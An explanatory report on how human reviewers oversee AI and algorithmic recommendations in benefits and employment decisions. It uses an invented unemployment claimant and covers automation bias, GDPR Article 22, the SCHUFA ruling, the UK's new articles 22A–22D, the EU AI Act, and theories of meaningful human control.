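# Human oversight of AI recommendations that affect vulnerable people's income

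## What a human reviewer does when an AI recommendation affects someone's income

Benefits offices, employment services and advice charities use computer systems to help decide whether a person receives money, how much, and what support comes with it. The organisations that run these systems usually say that a human makes the final decision. Under this arrangement, called human oversight, a staff member reviews the system's output and accepts, changes or rejects it before it affects anyone.

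A recommendation is any output of such a system that a person should consider before acting, such as a score, a category, a proposed decision or a drafted answer. The system may be a recent AI model or a much older fixed algorithm. The reviewer is the person who checks the recommendation before it takes effect. Often this is a caseworker, a frontline worker in government or a charity who handles clients' claims or advises them. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the recommendation.

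Official descriptions of human oversight tend to establish little more than that a reviewer exists. California's unemployment agency uses a fraud-detection tool and tells state legislators, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), that people review all of the tool's output. The entry does not give the number of claims each reviewer handles, how long a review lasts or how often reviewers disagree with the tool. Without such figures, legislators cannot tell whether reviewers check the output carefully or simply sign off on it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six state and county systems, judges whether oversight is merely nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. That is a usable first test, though reviewers may also reject few recommendations because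 the system is very accurate.

### The path of a claim

The following invented claim shows where AI recommendations enter the process. Ruth Keller, a night aide in a nursing home, quits after months as the only aide on her floor. The next morning, with rent due in twelve days, she applies for unemployment benefit. She enters her earnings and writes that she quit because the job had stopped being safe.

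Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe how Colorado handles such an application. An adjudicator, the official who rules on eligibility, must decide whether Ruth earned enough during the qualifying period and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. The state also notifies the employer, who may dispute her account. Ruth's employer replies that she walked out without notice.

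Fraud-detection software may compare an applicant's details with outside databases and sort the claim by risk before the adjudicator reads it. California's tool rates each claim as high, medium or low risk, and staff use the rating to help decide whether to ask the claimant for more information. For Ruth, a high rating would mean a request for documents and probably a wait.

Because Ruth and her employer disagree, the adjudicator next has to gather facts by questioning one or both of them, which can take weeks. Many Colorado adjudicators had built up private banks of questions, which they copied and adapted for each claim. Magesh and colleagues gave a group of them a language model that suggests topics and drafts questions, which the adjudicator can reword, delete or add to. The draft doesn't decide the claim, but its wording can affect the answers the adjudicator gets. Asking Ruth "Whom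 did you tell about the staffing, and when?" is more likely to bring out the answer that could win her claim than asking "Why did you leave without notice?"

The adjudicator may also have a question about the law, such as whether understaffing counts as good cause for quitting. Colorado's labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words, and one adjudicator in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years in the job. A chatbot that can answer her question in seconds is therefore appealing.

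A system can also propose the decision itself. Nevada's employment agency planned this for appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The software checks the hearing record and documents against state law and drafts a ruling, which takes effect only when the referee who conducted the hearing signs it. In Ruth's case, the adjudicator makes the first decision, before any appeal. If the decision is in her favor, payment begins; otherwise, she receives a notice and may appeal to an administrative law judge. State and federal quality teams also audit a random sample of determinations every quarter.

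An employment service may also run Ruth's details through a profiling tool, which sorts jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work or their assumed need for help. Fredriksson and Rambjer's *Prediction versus discretion* studies one such tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service. The tool predicts the risk of long-term unemployment and recommends support for the people at highest risk, while caseworkers make the final assignment. If Ruth takes a refusal to an advice charity, the adviser may ask a chatbot how long she has to appeal. She can lose her claim because of a wrong answer, just as she can because of a wrong ruling.

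### Rules, scores and language models

AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* covers eight European countries, where welfare offices use systems ranging from static decision trees to predictive risk scores and language models. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) classes all of these as AI, because bad input data can spoil any of them and all of them reduce the room for judgement. That grouping makes sense for claimants, since a wrongful refusal does the same harm whatever produced it, but a reviewer needs a different check for each kind of system.

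Fixed rules are the easiest for a reviewer to follow. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool used by a Dutch city. Programmers turn the written law on welfare eligibility into explicit conditions, legal experts validate the result, and caseworkers consult the tool when they decide. With such a tool, a reviewer can in principle compare Ruth's earnings with the threshold and see which condition she failed. But the rule may be miscoded, or the data may be wrong. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a caseworker accepts a refusal based on out-of-date records, because a tool that merely "implements the law" seems to leave no room for error. The researchers built the case from documents, interviews and workshops with eight participants, so it shows a way review could fail but does not record an actual failure.

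A statistical score comes from patterns in past cases. Suppose the profiling tool gives Ruth a 70% chance of still being out of work in a year. Neither her file nor the outcome can prove that figure right or wrong, because someone with a 70% chance of being out of work may still find a job. Checking whether the tool's percentages are accurate requires the records of many similar people. The reviewer can check the inputs and add facts the model lacks, such as a job offer that arrived yesterday.

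Even an accurate score may lead to the wrong decision. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, distinguishes giving programme places to the jobseekers at highest risk from giving them to those the programme would help most. These may not be the same people, so a caseworker could in theory improve on an algorithm that predicts perfectly.

A reader can check a language model's prose line by line, but that may not reveal what the model left out. In Nevada's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director said that neither problem still occurred. A referee could catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but would have to go back to the file to discover a missed document, because the ruling would still read smoothly.

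A reviewer who goes back to the file uses up the time that the tool should save. The Nevada agency expected the tool to produce a ruling in five minutes and a person to check it in another 10 to 30, compared with anything from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. For the simplest appeals, the tool and the check together take longer than a person alone. For complicated ones, they save time only if the referee doesn't repeat the whole job. The state's contract with Google set a standard of nine in ten rulings judged correct by state workers, so a system could meet it and still leave the referee one wrong ruling in every ten to catch.

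### Caseload, time, data and the power to amend

Suppose a system proposes to refuse Ruth's claim on the grounds that she quit without good cause. The proposal is wrong. Ruth had uploaded a photograph of three text messages in which she told her supervisor that she was alone on the floor, and the system did not use it. Whether the adjudicator corrects the error depends on four conditions.

Caseload is the number of claims one reviewer is responsible for. Ruth's adjudicator opens the photograph and wants to ask the employer about the messages, but she has 200 other claims waiting. Asking would keep Ruth's claim open for another fortnight, so she decides on what she has and the refusal stands. Heavy caseloads are also one reason agencies buy these tools, so the shortage of staff that leads an agency to adopt a tool can also leave reviewers too little time to check its recommendations. *Transforming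 Public Service* (2025), from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, presents the agency's appeals project as an answer to limited staffing and the struggle to issue decisions on time.

The time allowed per case limits review separately from the number of cases. An adjudicator who has only ten claims but a target of four minutes for each will read the proposed reasons, find them coherent and approve them without opening the attachments.

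A reviewer who has an hour for a case can still fail if she lacks access to the underlying data. Her screen may show the proposed decision and a summary of the file, while a relevant photograph is stored in another system that she cannot open, and rereading the summary won't show her what it omits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a related difficulty at the appeal stage, where hearing officers often defer to the algorithm or cannot reach a different result because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria.

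The power to amend is the reviewer's legal, technical and practical ability to change the result, the data behind it or the reasons given for it. If the adjudicator finds the photograph and believes Ruth, but the software only allows the adjudicator to approve the refusal or send it back for reprocessing, Ruth may be refused again. If the adjudicator can reverse the refusal but cannot add a quarter's wages missing from the record, Ruth may qualify and still receive too little every week.

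A reviewer may also have formal authority to override a recommendation but find it hard to use. One participant in the Dutch workshops raised the possibility that caseworkers, already short of time, must write a justification for quality-assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation. If agreeing requires no justification, it is the faster way to finish a case. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats overrides as a resource limited by managers' scrutiny, staff capacity and the number of available places, so a caseworker who uses one today has less room to use another later. The number of places matters more for a training course than for a benefit to which the claimant has a legal right, but scrutiny and staff capacity affect both.

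None of these conditions can substitute for another. The law has its own standard, meaningful human involvement, for distinguishing decisions a person actually makes from those a machine effectively makes.

### Why the client's position matters

A client is vulnerable if a wrong decision would seriously harm them and they have little ability to notice or contest it. Ruth has no savings. If no payment arrives within twelve days, she will have to borrow, fall behind on the rent or go without something else. If she loses her flat, back pay two months later will not restore it. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity told CalMatters (2025) that people who lose unemployment benefits may lose the means to pay for housing, food and child care. She was discussing an algorithm that California's unemployment agency used in 2020.

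Recipients bear the loss when an agency wrongly suspends a benefit, reclaims money or imposes a penalty, whereas the public budget bears it when the agency wrongly pays. Errors that harm recipients can affect a great many people before anyone stops them. Michigan introduced a model in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims, and Magesh and colleagues report that it led the state to falsely accuse more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

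Appeals should catch errors that reviewers miss, but many people do not appeal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that the agency's notice is often the only justification a food-benefit claimant in California sees. Such notices are generally confusing, contradictory or vague, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, and a claimant who wants one explained may need several trips to an office or hours on the telephone. Claimants often have no lawyer. Ruth may read "voluntary quit", remember that she did quit, and conclude that the state is right.

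If she does not challenge the refusal, her file looks like any other closed case, and the mistake may never be found unless somebody looks for it. The Dutch city did not track Avola's error rate. Asked in an official impact assessment how it measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, though de Troya and colleagues allow that the contractor may have tested the tool more rigorously than the document shows. Random audits can catch some wrong refusals because they do not depend on complaints. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals of food benefits in the United States are incorrect. The estimate does not separate refusals that involved AI from those that did not, so it cannot show whether AI helps or harms, but it suggests that there may be many wrong refusals to find.

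Some applicants lose their claims before any reviewer considers whether they qualify. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) is about people who were denied food benefits because they could not get an interview. It gives a baseline procedural denial rate of about 30% in Los Angeles in 2018–2019. Carefully checking proposed eligibility decisions does not help applicants whose claims fail because they cannot get through by phone.

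### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a recommendation that is wrong. An adjudicator who sees Ruth's three messages but approves the refusal because they assume the system must have weighed them has over-relied on it. So has an adjudicator who approves the refusal without access to the photograph. Training in scepticism might help the first adjudicator, but the second needs access to the file.

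Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Suppose the system had taken the messages into account and proposed to pay Ruth, but the adjudicator saw it make two mistakes last week, no longer trusts it, and refuses the claim on the employer's word. Ruth then loses her rent money because a human overrode the system. An office that only urges its staff to disagree more often may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

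To count either error, researchers have to establish which decision was right, and benefits records often do not show it. Some of the best studies come from neighbouring fields, chiefly child protection and the funding of care. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, for example, randomised access to an algorithm among workers who allocate child protection investigations. Access reduced hospitalisations related to maltreatment, according to Stockholm University's *New Working Paper*. Researchers can count hospital admissions far more easily than rightful claims that nobody pursued. Such studies can show what trained staff do when they have a score beside the case file, but they cannot supply an error rate for an unemployment office, where the adjudicator decides what the law entitles Ruth to rather than predicting danger to a child.

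## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

European data protection law protects people more against decisions a machine makes alone than against decisions an official makes with a machine's help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and refusing someone unemployment benefit has a legal effect. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the wording, which the UK kept when it left the EU. The GDPR allows such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency that wants to automate refusals would normally need a law authorising it to do so. Australian social security law, for instance, lets computer programs make decisions in the responsible official's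 name.

Most disputes about Article 22 concern the word "solely". In guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European regulators rejected the literal reading, under which a single click by an official would take a decision outside the article. Under the guidance, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

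The guidance covers access to the case data and the power to amend, two of the four conditions that decide whether Ruth Keller's adjudicator can correct a wrong refusal. It sets no limit on caseload and no minimum time.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every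 time.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

For a benefits office, the ruling makes what reviewers do matter more than their job description. The office may fall under Article 22 even if a caseworker signs every file, provided the score determines the outcome in nearly all of them. But the court didn't define "strongly" or say how often reviewers must agree with a score before it counts as a decision. The case also involved a score that one company passed to another, whereas an employment service often calculates the score and acts on it itself.

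The Austrian employment service's profiling tool puts jobseekers into three groups, and the group affects the support they get. Caseworkers could move a person to a different group. The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020. A federal court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that caseworkers made the final decision. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that caseworkers' formal power to depart from the result was not enough. The lower court had to establish how far a jobseeker's predicted chance of finding work determined the grouping in practice, a factual question that the service's internal rules cannot settle.

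The Dutch data protection authority has tried to help organisations answer that question before anyone sues. In March 2025 it consulted on guidance on meaningful human intervention, with questions about the reviewer, the design of the system, the work process and the organisation's governance. According to the guidance, time pressure can reduce a review to a formality. This adds time to the legal discussion as a third condition, but only as something for organisations to consider, and the guidance sets no figure for it.

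### The UK's new articles

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A puts the regulators' earlier interpretation into statute by defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person.

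The law now attaches different consequences to a familiar-looking definition. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under the old law, an agency whose reviewers merely signed off on refusals needed one of the exceptions. Now it can usually continue if it gives claimants the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell them about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

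Automation remains harder to justify if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health information. To automate a decision on a disability claim, an agency would generally need either the claimant's explicit consent, or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a recognised ground of substantial public interest. Under Article 22D, ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

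Human involvement happens before a decision takes effect and determines whether the safeguards apply. Human intervention under Article 22C happens afterwards, and only if the claimant asks for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the difference in a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The person who intervenes should have all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used, and must look at any new evidence the claimant sends.

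That would suit Ruth, because the system had ignored her photograph of her text messages. But she would have to ask, and the agency would have up to a month to respond, or up to three if her request was complex. Her rent is due in twelve days. If the agency could show that an official had been meaningfully involved from the start, she would have no Article 22C rights, though she would still have the ordinary right to appeal against a benefits decision.

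An agency can therefore benefit from describing its reviewers as meaningfully involved. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It treats some human involvement in many systems as evidence that fully automated decisions are rare. This evidence is weak, because the involvement may not be meaningful. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the ICO itself found human review in recruitment was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied in organisations that claimed to have it. Applicants did not know that automated decisions were part of the process.

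Surveys of employers do little to settle the matter. The impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, cover AI of every kind and do not show how many wrong outputs the checking caught. The UK's public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 government systems by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and for scoring risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

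### What the British regulator would accept

The most detailed account of meaningful involvement is in another of the ICO's draft chapters, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), dated 31 March. It is apparently still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May, and a list of ICO projects gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance products on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It had by then changed its name and structure, with the Information Commission taking over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

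The older guidance remains available until the new text is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The new guidance will also inform a code of practice that Parliament has required the ICO to write. In August, Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the code as still in preparation and advised companies to start assessing their systems without waiting for it.

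The draft gives a non-exhaustive list of five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer should also have enough training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

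These criteria apply to every decision about a person. An office that checks one claim in twenty has no meaningful involvement in the other nineteen, so the ICO rules out occasional spot checks. Designing the system, or entering the data before it decides, does not count as meaningful involvement either. The organisation should record how the human took part, which could give a court some of the evidence that the Austrian judges found missing.

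Two of the draft's examples concern benefits and work. In one, a social security system uses profiling to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay, with no person involved. This is a solely automated decision that has a legal effect and also affects the claimant's livelihood. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager looks at the records before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement.

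Both are easy cases. A manager can take a minute to check a clocking-in record against the rule on lateness, and can ask the employee about a late train. A caseworker looking at a risk score has no such record to check the score against. The chapter gives no example of what critics fear most, a reviewer who opens every case and hurriedly approves nearly all of them.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays two points from earlier ICO advice that are missing from the five criteria. The first is that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The second is that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate a genuine assessment, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Organisations can use the second point to apply the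 SCHUFA reasoning in practice. It also avoids treating agreement as proof of failure, since a reviewer who often agrees can still show evidence of a genuine assessment, such as notes, queries to the employer or a corrected wage record.

Another gap in the draft concerns fixed rules. The draft does not treat everything a computer produces as a decision. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the business as having taken the decision. By the same reasoning, a program that refuses every claimant whose recorded earnings fall below a legal threshold may not be making a decision, so Articles 22A to 22D may not apply. But the recorded earnings may be wrong, and Ruth would lose the same money. The draft doesn't work through such a case, and a court might well treat a refusal of benefit differently from a refused payment card.

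### Rules for AI systems and for the people who oversee them

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This requirement applies even when a caseworker makes the decision, whereas under data protection law, enough human involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automation.

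Article 14 mainly binds the company that builds the system. The company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough colleagues and time, though the article leaves the agency to work out how much.

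Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits. The Act also leaves out some systems that benefits offices depend on. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a decision tree like the Dutch city's Avola tool may fall outside it. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it performs only a preparatory task and does no profiling. A tool that suggests interview questions, like Colorado's, might qualify for this exemption if an EU agency used it.

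New York State's lawmakers defined the reviewer's powers more directly in the LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024 and which concerned state agencies' use of automated systems, including in public assistance. In the version the legislature first passed, "meaningful human review" meant review by one or more people who understand the system's risks and limits, are trained in it and have authority to intervene, including by approving, denying or modifying any decision the system recommended. The legislature amended the Act in 2025, so this definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to what a New York caseworker can now rely on.

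The best legal protection for reviewers is in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery firms. These companies must employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions on workers. Those people must have the authority to override the decisions, and the company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for using it. Someone who reviews an algorithm's suspension of a courier's account may therefore be better protected than someone who reviews an algorithm's decision to stop a claimant's benefit. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

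The table compares the texts on the four conditions. An empty cell means that the test itself has no express requirement on the point.

| Text | Caseload | Time per case | Case data | Power to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidance on Article 22 | | | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| ICO draft criteria | | Review comes before the decision applies; no minimum length | Reviewer takes relevant data and factors into account | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
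| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Support" for overseers, with no number | | Overseers can interpret the output; no express right to the case file | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output |
| LOADinG Act, as first passed | | | Reviewers understand the system; no express right to the case file | Reviewers can approve, deny or modify |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough staff for effective oversight | | | Authority to override, with protection from reprisals |

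Every text in the table covers the power to amend, but none sets a minimum time for review. Lawmakers may have good reason to avoid a number, since four minutes is plenty for a duplicate claim but far too little for a disputed resignation. Without a minimum, though, an agency can meet every requirement of a test and still set a target that leaves no time to read the file.

This body of law largely leaves out advice charities. If Ruth's adviser asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal and passes on a wrong date, the chatbot's answer probably doesn't count as a decision about her under the GDPR or the UK articles. The AI Act's entry on benefits covers public authorities and those acting on their behalf, which would not normally include an independent adviser. The charity therefore decides whether anyone checks the answer.

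### Four minutes, a bare score and a manager's approval

Suppose Ruth's claim goes to an office where the caseworker has four minutes per case. The screen shows a score of 82 out of 100 for "risk of ineligibility", with no reasons, and a proposed refusal. The caseworker can confirm the refusal with one click. To change it, the caseworker has to request a manager's approval.

Under the GDPR, a court would probably start with how the office behaves. If caseworkers confirm nearly every refusal that the score suggests, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the score is the decision. The manager's role weakens the office's position, because when a caseworker confirms a refusal, the only person who looked at the file had no authority to change the outcome. The office could argue that the caseworker and manager together have that authority, but this is true only for claims that the caseworker sends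 to the manager. If the court treated the score as the decision, the refusal would be unlawful unless a law authorised it and protected Ruth's rights.

The arrangement probably fails under the British draft too, though for different reasons. The caseworker sees only the number 82, so she cannot consider the factors behind it and may not understand the system's logic. She also lacks the authority to change the decision alone. The four-minute reviews are harder to challenge, because the office could reply that its staff do assess each case and that the draft sets no minimum time. If the arrangement does fail, the office could still lawfully refuse claims this way, as long as it offered the Article 22C safeguards and met the conditions on sensitive data. Ruth would get an explanation and the right to request a human review, but she would now have to find the mistake herself.

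The office would have less leeway under the AI Act once the Act's high-risk rules apply. A bare score is hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and a caseworker who needs permission to reverse it may not have the authority that Article 26 requires. The office could not fix these failures by declaring the decision automated. It might fare better under New York's original wording, which referred to "one or more individuals" and so seems to allow the caseworker and manager to share the power.

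The simplest repair would be to let the caseworker reverse a refusal herself, with the manager checking a sample afterwards. The office would then meet the requirement of authority almost everywhere, but she would still have only four minutes and an unexplained score. Australian aged care rules, by contrast, bar assessors from changing an algorithm's result.

### Does requiring a human reviewer make things worse?

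Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules of this kind rest on a mistake, because people mostly cannot do what the rules ask of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited or restricted solely automated decisions, others insisted that officials keep discretion, and others required their input to be meaningful. He compared the policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice, including experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. He concluded that people struggle to judge how good a recommendation is, that they rely too much on some and wrongly override others, and that explanations do not reliably help.

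Green's second objection is that requiring human review can make a risky system seem legitimate. If a law permits the system on condition that a human reviews it, and the human can't do so effectively, the condition reassures people without protecting them. An agency can then adopt a system that it would otherwise struggle to defend. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who signed. In the office with the four-minute target, the caseworker would take the blame even though the agency designed the job.

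Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. If research showed that the people overseeing the algorithm could not catch its errors, adding human oversight would no longer make the algorithm acceptable.

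Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's purpose. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns appeals to individual justice, the idea that officials should judge each person on the merits of their own situation. A model that generalises from past claims treats Ruth as one of the many people who quit without notice. On this view, someone has to consider whether her reasons set her apart, even if human review doesn't reduce mistakes overall. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers put people into automated processes for many purposes, including taking responsibility, protecting dignity and slowing the process down. They want the law to state which purpose a reviewer serves and to equip the reviewer for it.

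The reply works against anyone who would abolish review because reviewers are imperfect, but it is much less help to the office in the example. Individual justice requires an official to read what the person sent, so a caseworker who never opens the photograph Ruth sent gives her no more individual justice than the software did. A reviewer who is there mainly to take responsibility benefits the agency. For someone who may lose her flat, correcting a wrong refusal matters more than any other purpose of review.

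Green's proposal also has difficulties. An agency testing its reviewers often could not tell from benefits records which decision was right, a problem researchers also face. Collecting the evidence takes time, and claimants may meanwhile wait in a slow manual system that also makes mistakes. An elected body could also approve a bad system because it expects savings. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, estimates that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31, a figure the ICO repeats in its impact assessment.

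Existing law requires much less proof than Green would. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must describe the human oversight. The British draft calls for organisations to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions after a challenge, and treats frequent changes as a sign that the system may be faulty. This monitoring would reveal some errors, but only in decisions that people challenge. Neither text requires an agency to test its reviewers on cases with known answers before relying on them.

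## What a reviewer needs in theory, and how to measure whether review works

An agency that wants to test its reviewers must first decide what a reviewer should be able to do. Two theories describe this in detail, one for the whole system of people and software and the other for the individual reviewer. Neither includes a standard for how good a review must be, so the agency also has to count the errors its reviewers remove and those they add.

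### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people to stay in charge of lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical definition meant to cover other automated decisions too. They argue that a person can take part in a process without controlling it, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Control also requires what they call tracking and tracing.

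Tracking means that the outcome depends on the human reasons that matter in the case. One way to check is to imagine different facts. Suppose the law accepts dangerous understaffing as good cause for quitting if the worker reported it first. A system that tracks this reason would propose to pay Ruth Keller if her file contained the messages to her supervisor, and to refuse her if she had told nobody. A system that proposes refusal either way does not track it, even if most people who quit without notice don't qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

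Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. In the weapons case, programmers may know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. A benefits office can have the same gap. The vendor's engineers know that the tool skips photographs but assume that adjudicators open the attachments. Ruth's adjudicator knows that she is responsible for the decision but assumes that the tool has read everything.

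This theory supports two of the four practical conditions for review: access to the case data and the power to amend the result. An adjudicator needs both to make the decision depend on Ruth's messages. Caseload and time matter only indirectly, because a reviewer without time cannot use the data or the power.

But the theory does not require a reviewer. The reasons that count may be those of a legislator or a designer, so a well-coded rule that runs unattended could satisfy both conditions. Control also does not guarantee a good result. An agency that knowingly uses a tool to refuse doubtful claims and save money may fully control it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can respond faultlessly to immediate reasons while failing to respond to more distant ones. For example, a tool that quickly writes plausible refusals helps an adjudicator clear her queue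 by five o'clock, but it defeats the legislature's aim of paying eligible people.

Researchers have found the theory hard to turn into measurements. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet the two conditions in practice. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tries to measure control in partially automated driving by combining data on drivers' behaviour with their sense of being in control. In a benefits office, a sense of being in control would be weak evidence, because an adjudicator who reads a polished summary may feel fully in control of a decision about a photograph she has never seen.

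### Four conditions on the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

In theory, a reviewer needs four things. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

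The table sets both theories against the practical conditions.

| Practical condition | Meaningful human control | Conditions on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | No direct counterpart | Self-control and epistemic access, which exhaustion weakens |
| Time per case | No direct counterpart | Epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power |
| Case data | Tracking | Epistemic access |
| Power to amend | Tracking | Causal power |
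| Outside the four | Tracing | Fitting intentions |

Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, which only seem to let a person change something. An adjudicator has a pseudo-option if all they can do with a refusal is send it back to software that keeps returning it. Requiring reviewers to justify each override leaves the option real but makes it unattractive. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

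The four practical conditions leave out fitting intentions. An adjudicator may have a light caseload, an hour per case, the whole file and full authority, and still approve every refusal because her manager rewards closed cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from reviewing badly.

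The account treats effectiveness as a matter of degree but doesn't specify how much is enough in a given setting, so an office can't use it to decide whether ten minutes is enough for a review. It also fits a single reviewer better than a chain of people. Several people can share responsibility under the account, but only if each of them meets its conditions. In the office where a caseworker reads the file and a manager approves any change, neither does, because only the caseworker has the knowledge and only the manager has the power.

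A reviewer can also meet all four conditions reasonably well and still make the office's decisions worse, if she overturns more good recommendations than bad ones. The office can check this by counting how many of each she overturns.

### When review reduces errors

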